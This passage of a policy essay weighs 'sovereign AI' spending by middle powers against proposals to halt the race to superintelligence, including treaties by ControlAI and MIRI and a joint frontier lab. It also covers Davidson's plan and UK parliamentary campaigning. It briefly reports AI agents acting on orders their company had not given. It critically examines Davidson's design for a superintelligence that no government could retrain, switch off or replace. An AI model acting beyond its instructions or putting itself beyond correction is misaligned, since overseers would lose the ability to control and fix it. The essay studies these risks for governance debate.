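Leicht argues that a cheaper version would be pointless. If Washington withholds the best models, a laboratory some months behind will not protect anyone, and if Washington keeps selling them, buying them is simpler. Leicht leaves open whether the plan is a proposal or a demonstration that nobody will ever carry it out.

The plan's budget has no line for safety. One per cent of it would be $5 billion, enough to run Britain's AI Security Institute for more than fifty years. The plan does include senior officials from each government, with expert teams like the one that became the British institute, but as liaisons between the laboratory and the governments. Leicht does not give them the job of testing the laboratory's models. Leicht also foresees that voters may turn against the project because frontier AI itself frightens them, and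 treats this as a problem to be solved with the $80 billion. Leicht assumes throughout that the people who own a frontier system will control it. If they might not, the coalition would be paying to add another competitor to the race at the point where, according to the formal models, an extra competitor does the most harm.

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra is a founder of EuroStack, a campaign for European technology best known for demanding that European public bodies buy European. She calls reliance on American laboratories vassalage. The metaphor suits the June shutdown, because a vassal has a lord who gives orders. It is less apt for July, when OpenAI's agents acted on orders that OpenAI had not given.

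Frazier separates strong AI sovereignty, in which the whole stack is domestic, from a weak form that relies partly on trusted allies. He thinks that if many countries pursued the strong form, governments would justify central control of AI on security grounds and steer money to military uses, which would alarm other governments into doing the same. He also thinks medicine, climate research and other public purposes would lose out. His remedies include public endowments, funded partly by a fixed share of military AI budgets, and agreements that give countries more access to technology in return for more openness and regular inspections.

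Frazier, writing in April 2025, does not discuss systems escaping human control. The harms he describes come from how states choose to use AI that works as intended. The inspections he proposes could still help keep AI under human control if inspectors checked how a laboratory supervises its models as well as where its chips went.

Since then, governments have mostly bought sovereignty of his weak kind. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the two editions of the index, which is a sign of movement, but such projects can still run on Nvidia chips.

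Caudron wants Europe to leave the frontier race and concentrate on using AI well, mostly with open-weight models that are good enough for ordinary work. He writes that someone who has to improve transport in Paris has no use for a Ferrari. He also rejects the fear that whoever wins the race will dominate everyone else, arguing that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order it depends on.

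This advice would keep Europe from becoming another frontier builder, but it would not protect Europe from a competitor's accident. Caudron does mention the dangers of the most powerful models and the incidents since the summer. However, his reassurance about superpowers assumes that someone decides whether to use the weapon. Fear of economic collapse may restrain a president, but it will not restrain an AI agent that nobody is directing.

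### Race, catch-up or subsidy

Very few of the 184 projects aim to reach the frontier. Most model projects with a known starting point adapt a foreign model to local languages and needs. CNAS counts 21 projects that train a model from scratch, and judges that all "lag far behind the frontier". About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3. Models trained by these projects can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it translated them better than one of Meta's models.

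South Korea's A.X K1 is among the most ambitious. The government wants to make the country one of the top three AI powers, and a consortium under SK Telecom trained the model from scratch on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, which is about 1.5% of what Woodward and Rogoyski consider a frontier cluster. The model uses 33 billion parameters at a time and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token:

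6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ calculations.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose systemic risks, and South Korea's own AI law sets its threshold for extra safety duties at 10²⁶. The national model is at a fifth of the first threshold and a fiftieth of the second. Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, but the programme seems unlikely to make OpenAI develop its models faster.

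"Catching up in adoption" describes the model projects reasonably well, and "industrial subsidy" describes much of the infrastructure. Governments are paying for data centres and cheap computing time in the hope that local companies will use them. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) finds further evidence in India and the UAE that most countries cannot achieve complete sovereignty, and a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls what they build in practice "partial sovereignty".

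National programmes can still intensify the race by funding laboratories that are already in it. MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, was one of the first investors in Stargate, the data centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. If American companies become the main customers of the gigafactories, European guarantees will have a similar effect on a smaller scale, giving an existing competitor more computing power without adding a new one. This effect is easy to miss in a count of national projects, and it may matter more than most of the models in the index.

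It is harder to say how much of this spending the word "sovereign" caused. Governments supported their AI industries before the label became popular. According to Chatham House, France told its national computing institute in 2018 to speed up the creation of companies from academic research. CNAS gives JUPITER as an example of a sovereign AI project, but the EU chose a site for it in June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out and well before Nvidia began to promote sovereign AI.

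Governments also had practical reasons to spend more after that. Models became much more useful, and CNAS (2026) attributed much of the interest in sovereign AI to worry that Washington might change its rules or use other countries' dependence as leverage. A government with that worry would probably have bought computing power whatever the programme was called. The United States and China, which together have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, reached that position without a programme called "sovereign".

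The word "sovereignty" may have influenced what governments bought more than how much they spent. A government that only wanted its companies to use AI could have paid for their subscriptions to foreign models. But once it has promised sovereignty, it needs something to show for it on its own territory, and a data centre is easier to show than a team of safety testers.

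## Attempts to build safety coalitions on national interest

Most governments that want independence in AI have bought data centres. Some safety campaigners think these governments should instead try to stop the race to superintelligence, because they will lose their independence whether somebody wins the race or the system escapes its makers. If ministers accepted this argument, countries that were unmoved by warnings about extinction would join AI safety efforts to protect their sovereignty. Campaigners have persuaded about 125 British legislators to call for binding rules, but no government has adopted any of the treaties the campaigners propose.

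### The Vassal's Wager

Conjecture, a London company that researches AI safety, and the campaign group ControlAI developed the argument in two papers. The first, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, predicts how states would behave if AI advanced fast and nobody agreed to stop it:

1. AI will eventually do most AI research. The country with the best AI will then also improve it fastest, so its lead will grow until no other state can resist it.
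2. Middle powers have little chance of winning such a race.
3. They cannot stop a superpower alone either. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but it would probably replace those supplies within a few years. A nuclear threat would be all-or-nothing, and nobody could say exactly what would trigger it.
4. A middle power will therefore be tempted to back one superpower and hope for the best, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".
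5. The wager pays off only if the superpower finishes first, keeps control of what it builds, avoids a devastating war with its rival, and then respects its ally's independence. The ally could do nothing about a betrayal.

If the four conditions in the last step were independent and each had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24%. A government that values its independence therefore has a reason to join other middle powers in stopping the race for everyone.

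In the formal models, a state that fears a rival races harder. A country that cannot race may react to the same fear by wanting the race to end. For middle powers, the fear of foreign domination and the fear of losing control of AI can therefore support the same policy.

The argument depends heavily on its first step. If AI stalls before it can do most AI research, a lead in capability will be less decisive, and backing a superpower will look more like an ordinary alliance. Allies can also bargain. Chatham House notes that the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to win access to advanced models, and calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That may be true while American companies need Emirati money and energy, but a superpower with superintelligence might not need either.

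The last step also does not establish the conclusion. Every middle power might gain if the others stopped the race, but each would gain most by leaving the most demanding work to them.

### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The two organisations' second paper proposes a treaty to deal with that problem. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. A country could sign early without taking on heavy burdens while the coalition was still too weak to matter, and without immediately antagonising the United States or China.

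The population condition is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce roughly 30% of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. Adding India would raise their share of the population to about 27%. Without India, they would need Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria, Mexico and others. A treaty first planned for worried US allies would therefore need formerly colonized countries to join, and those countries would want a say in its terms.

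Once the treaty was in force, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. They would also agree red lines for dangerous AI research, each with a penalty that all members would impose together. Penalties would escalate from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Conjecture and ControlAI hope this pressure would lead more countries to join, until one superpower joined and the other could no longer refuse.

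The treaty's import restrictions would hurt its members early. European politicians protested in June when Washington cut off their access to Anthropic's newest models, and under the treaty their own governments would be limiting access to American AI. Those governments could defend the limits only to voters who already feared superintelligence. The appeal to independence therefore cannot replace the safety argument, because without that argument the treaty looks harmful to its own members.

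Delay would also weaken the treaty. A superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence might tolerate even complete isolation for a while, leaving the coalition with only more dangerous measures.

### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, starts with the United States and China, which the first treaty leaves until last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives decisions to an Executive Council with these two countries as its first members. Scher and colleagues reason that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Other states would join because of the two superpowers' influence, to gain security and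 access to AI infrastructure, or to avoid sanctions.

The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Members would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how both were used. They would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe models. MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles also lists procedures for disputes and withdrawal. As a last resort, states could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against sites that were building superintelligence.

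This design protects human control but does little to protect the national control of states outside the council. South Korea's A.X K1 took about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, twice the limit. Seoul would have to give up training such models, which pose little danger, under rules it had little part in writing. India's old complaint about the nuclear treaty would apply too, although the two leading states would also give up new frontier models.

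Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would surrender America's lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and forgo useful AI, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Under a milder plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" in which several companies would keep advancing, but slowly.

### A jointly built frontier model

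*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), led by Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, proposes that middle powers build a frontier model together. It argues that countries without one must either depend on American or Chinese systems or avoid them and be weaker for it. Half a year before Washington blocked Anthropic's models, it warned that a frontier state could threaten to cut off access completely.

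The memo argues that countries would have enough resources if they pooled them. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The memo projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, though both figures come with cautions in its notes. It expected five European gigafactories to deliver their chips by 2027, but the European Commission now hopes to start building them that year. American companies would still supply most of the chips.

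The blueprint protects its members' national control and adds another frontier AI developer. It discusses safety mainly as "responsible AI development", which would attract researchers and customers and bring legitimacy. Other laboratories might copy this approach as they competed for staff. In the formal models, a careful newcomer does little good unless its rivals also become more careful.

The memo's 29 authors include a member of the Future of Life Institute and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed that institute's call to prohibit superintelligence a month earlier. Wanting publicly accountable AI is consistent with wanting a ban on superintelligence, but the memo aims to "reach and then track or even surpass the AI frontier". If the frontier leads to superintelligence, the partnership would at some point have to stop keeping up, and the memo gives no stopping point.

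### A superintelligence that refuses to conquer

Tom Davidson of Forethought assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and asks how countries such as Britain and Japan could avoid subjection to the United States. He does not recommend that they build their own frontier models.

In the first stage of Davidson's plan, the participating countries keep as much leverage as they can. They host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to AI, buy shares in the leading companies and support American foreign policy. They also prepare to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington withholds its best models. Later they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if America broke its promise.

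In the second stage, they use that leverage to have superintelligence designed so that it refuses to help the United States or China crush them. The promise would be binding only if the American government could not retrain the system, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or bomb the buildings it runs in. Davidson admits that, on a pessimistic view, this means "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". Other countries would also find the arrangement very hard to verify, a task he compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

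The two kinds of control conflict directly in this plan. It protects countries' independence by creating a system that no government could overrule, a "sovereign" in Bostrom's sense. If its designers had made a mistake about its goals, nobody could correct that mistake. Selling chips to China in the first stage is also dangerous because it would narrow the gap between the two leading countries, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a narrower gap makes the one ahead less careful.

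| Design | Whose control it protects | Does it add a builder? |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture and ControlAI's treaty | People's control over AI, and members' independence | No, it tries to stop the existing ones |
| MIRI's agreement | People's control over AI, under American and Chinese supervision | No, and it would end some national models |
| The multinational blueprint | Its members' national control | Yes, at the frontier |
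| Davidson's plan | Middle powers' independence, eventually at the expense of human control | No, but it might help the builder in second place |

### Leicht's criticism

In January 2026 Leicht praised the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty as "admirably honest" about what it would take to stop a superpower, but said those same demands made it impossible to persuade governments to join. The treaty gives a government that changes its mind no way to withdraw, and it rewards any member that defects. More generally, Leicht thinks safety advocates ask middle powers to use scarce leverage for the benefit of the whole world. A government would use its influence with Washington to seek rules for American laboratories instead of better terms for itself, and would face retaliation for doing so.

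He adds that this discredits the advocates at home, because officials come to see them as willing to trade away the national interest and stop listening to them on defence or jobs. Some safety groups that have turned to sovereignty arguments now work quietly and avoid association with the rest of the movement. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style". Foreign regulation worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and campaigners who openly aim to constrain America make even modest treaties harder to get.

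Leicht wants them to work on national resilience, which for him includes protecting the economy as well as defending against misuse. If AI takes over jobs, the American government can at least tax the companies that profit, while other countries may lose both the wages and the tax revenue. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their economies and public services. Leicht also thinks a stronger group of middle powers might one day influence AI development after all.

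Leicht's advice has since moved towards building. According to Reed, he now favours the allied frontier laboratory costed in *The Moonshot*. In *The Future’s Not Set*, a short response to that essay, guywj worries that the $500 billion price will become an argument for doing nothing.

### Replies from the other side

Neither Conjecture nor ControlAI seems to have answered Leicht by name. The closest thing to an answer is *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026). Miotti argues that a ban would not sacrifice national interests, because no country gains from a technology that could overpower its own security forces, whoever builds it. The supply chain is also narrow enough to police, since one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips and one in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them.

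This is a good answer to the charge that safety is purely altruistic. It does not answer Leicht's point about desertion, because a country can want a ban and still prefer to leave enforcement to others. Miotti also proposes that the United States prohibit superintelligence first and then lead the coalition, which avoids a fight with Washington but makes the plan depend on persuading it. He acknowledges that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation", and replies that people once said the same about controlling nuclear weapons. That precedent is mixed, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

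MIRI's technical governance team responds to the related objection that countries outside an agreement would keep developing advanced AI. It argues that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible if the United States is a member. A coalition of middle powers would control only some of these and would be using them against the United States, which designs most of the chips.

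Other analysts share Leicht's expectation of American retaliation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects it even against a modest programme of joint purchasing and industrial AI. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences or use security alliances to discourage members. Brookings therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their place in the chip supply chain as leverage, but both the treaty and Davidson's plan require roughly that kind of pressure.

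Leicht has the stronger argument about sanctions. No middle power has shown any sign of embargoing the United States over AI research, and most depend on it for defence. His claim that safety campaigning discredits the campaigners is weaker. In January he wrote that "no one's gotten very far in selling" the idea that preventing extinction is a national priority. By September the leaders of 21 countries had called for mandatory testing of frontier models, and in November the British prime minister made human control a theme of Britain's G20 presidency. The Hugging Face break-in probably did more than any campaigner to bring about these steps, but the campaigners' reputation evidently did not prevent them.

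Critics of the case for resilience should take seriously its practical appeal to people outside the United States. A Canadian who responded in *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?* had previously thought the only way to contribute was to get a job at an American organisation. But resilience work can at most complement efforts to influence the frontier laboratories, and Leicht himself thinks some organisations should keep making the global case.

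### ControlAI's record with legislators

ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside evaluation, reports that the group briefs legislators individually about extinction risk and asks each one to publicly support binding regulation. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed a statement that also recognises superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. They make up less than a tenth of the two houses but come from several parties.

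ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. It also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In a Lords debate in January 2026, one peer asked the government to prevent superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

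A ban has fewer supporters than regulation. In September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back a bill against superintelligence and to seek a global agreement through the G20, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The number may be smaller partly because campaigners had less time to collect names. People who disagree about where sovereignty should lie can evidently agree that it should not pass to a machine. The signatories include Arlene Foster, a unionist who once led Northern Ireland's government, and members of the Scottish National Party, which wants Scotland to leave the United Kingdom.

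Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes his appeal to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. It also reports his claim that a "truly sovereign" Britain could not allow anyone to develop superintelligence there. He had also written a post for ControlAI titled "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

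ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's proposal, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, bypass or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition covers both a system that nobody directs and one that faithfully serves a private owner, so a single test addresses both human control and the authority of the state. Anyone who builds such a system could face life imprisonment. The prohibition also binds the Crown, so a British government could not build one in the name of independence.

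The draft would also restrict weaker systems. It would require ministers to write rules to stop developers from materially improving certain "precursor skills", including the ability to break into computer networks without human direction, and it would ban work on automating AI research. A British frontier laboratory could hardly operate under those rules, so the demand is strict even though its supporters describe it in terms of sovereignty.

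Some supporters of the ban also want investment in national AI. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's British campaign, told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*) that success would mean recognition of the threat, guardrails and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". These aims are compatible if the money goes to testing, computing power for researchers or specialised models. If it went to a frontier laboratory, the investment would work against her safety aims.

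Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, redefines AI sovereignty in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He accepts the government's view that AI sovereignty is vital, then writes that "true AI sovereignty involves ensuring that humanity remains in control of AI". He proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states. This argument may persuade ministers who already talk about sovereignty, but it does not address their worry about relying on American suppliers.

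It is doubtful that appeals to sovereignty recruited any of these legislators. ControlAI's briefings were about extinction, and the statement most of them signed refers to security. Sobel and Browne made their appeals after more than a hundred colleagues had signed. Those appeals may help hold the coalition together or reach ministers, but the record so far is mainly evidence that legislators will listen to a blunt warning about extinction.

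The campaign has not changed the law. The government refused to support the bill, and private members' bills rarely pass without such support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were considering narrower action on national security risks. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as unable to agree on how far its rules should go. Burnham's Manchester Compact uses the G20 presidency, as the letter had asked, but contains no ban.

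Another parliamentarian, Ben Lake, belongs to Plaid Cymru, which wants independence for Wales. In *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, Mansfield (2026) reported in October that Lake would ask for an international agreement to control superintelligence.

### What governments have actually signed

No government has signed the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty, MIRI's agreement or the multinational blueprint. The agreements that do exist ask for much less.

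The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the closest thing to a working safety coalition of governments. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, launched it with the EU in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have tested models together, first for how they answer in different languages and later for how they behave as agents. The results help institutes compare methods, and a small country can learn from tests it could not afford alone. But the network cannot inspect a laboratory or stop a training run, and its members have no duty to act on what they find. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and called it a network for measurement, evaluation and science.

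The only binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A military laboratory that lost control of a model could therefore fall outside the treaty.

Countries have been quicker to join coalitions that offer them supplies. Brookings counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on minerals, chips and computing power, and 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. A draft US State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, would bar partners from combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If it did,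 a middle power might have to choose between its chip supply and an independent safety coalition.

Governments have also used sovereignty and security to refuse outside limits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration in February 2025, and the British government complained that it did not adequately address national security. At the UN Security Council that September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI, citing national independence and sovereignty. Miotti and Browne use sovereignty to argue for a prohibition, but the government of the United States, which has more frontier laboratories than any other country, has so far used it to refuse one.
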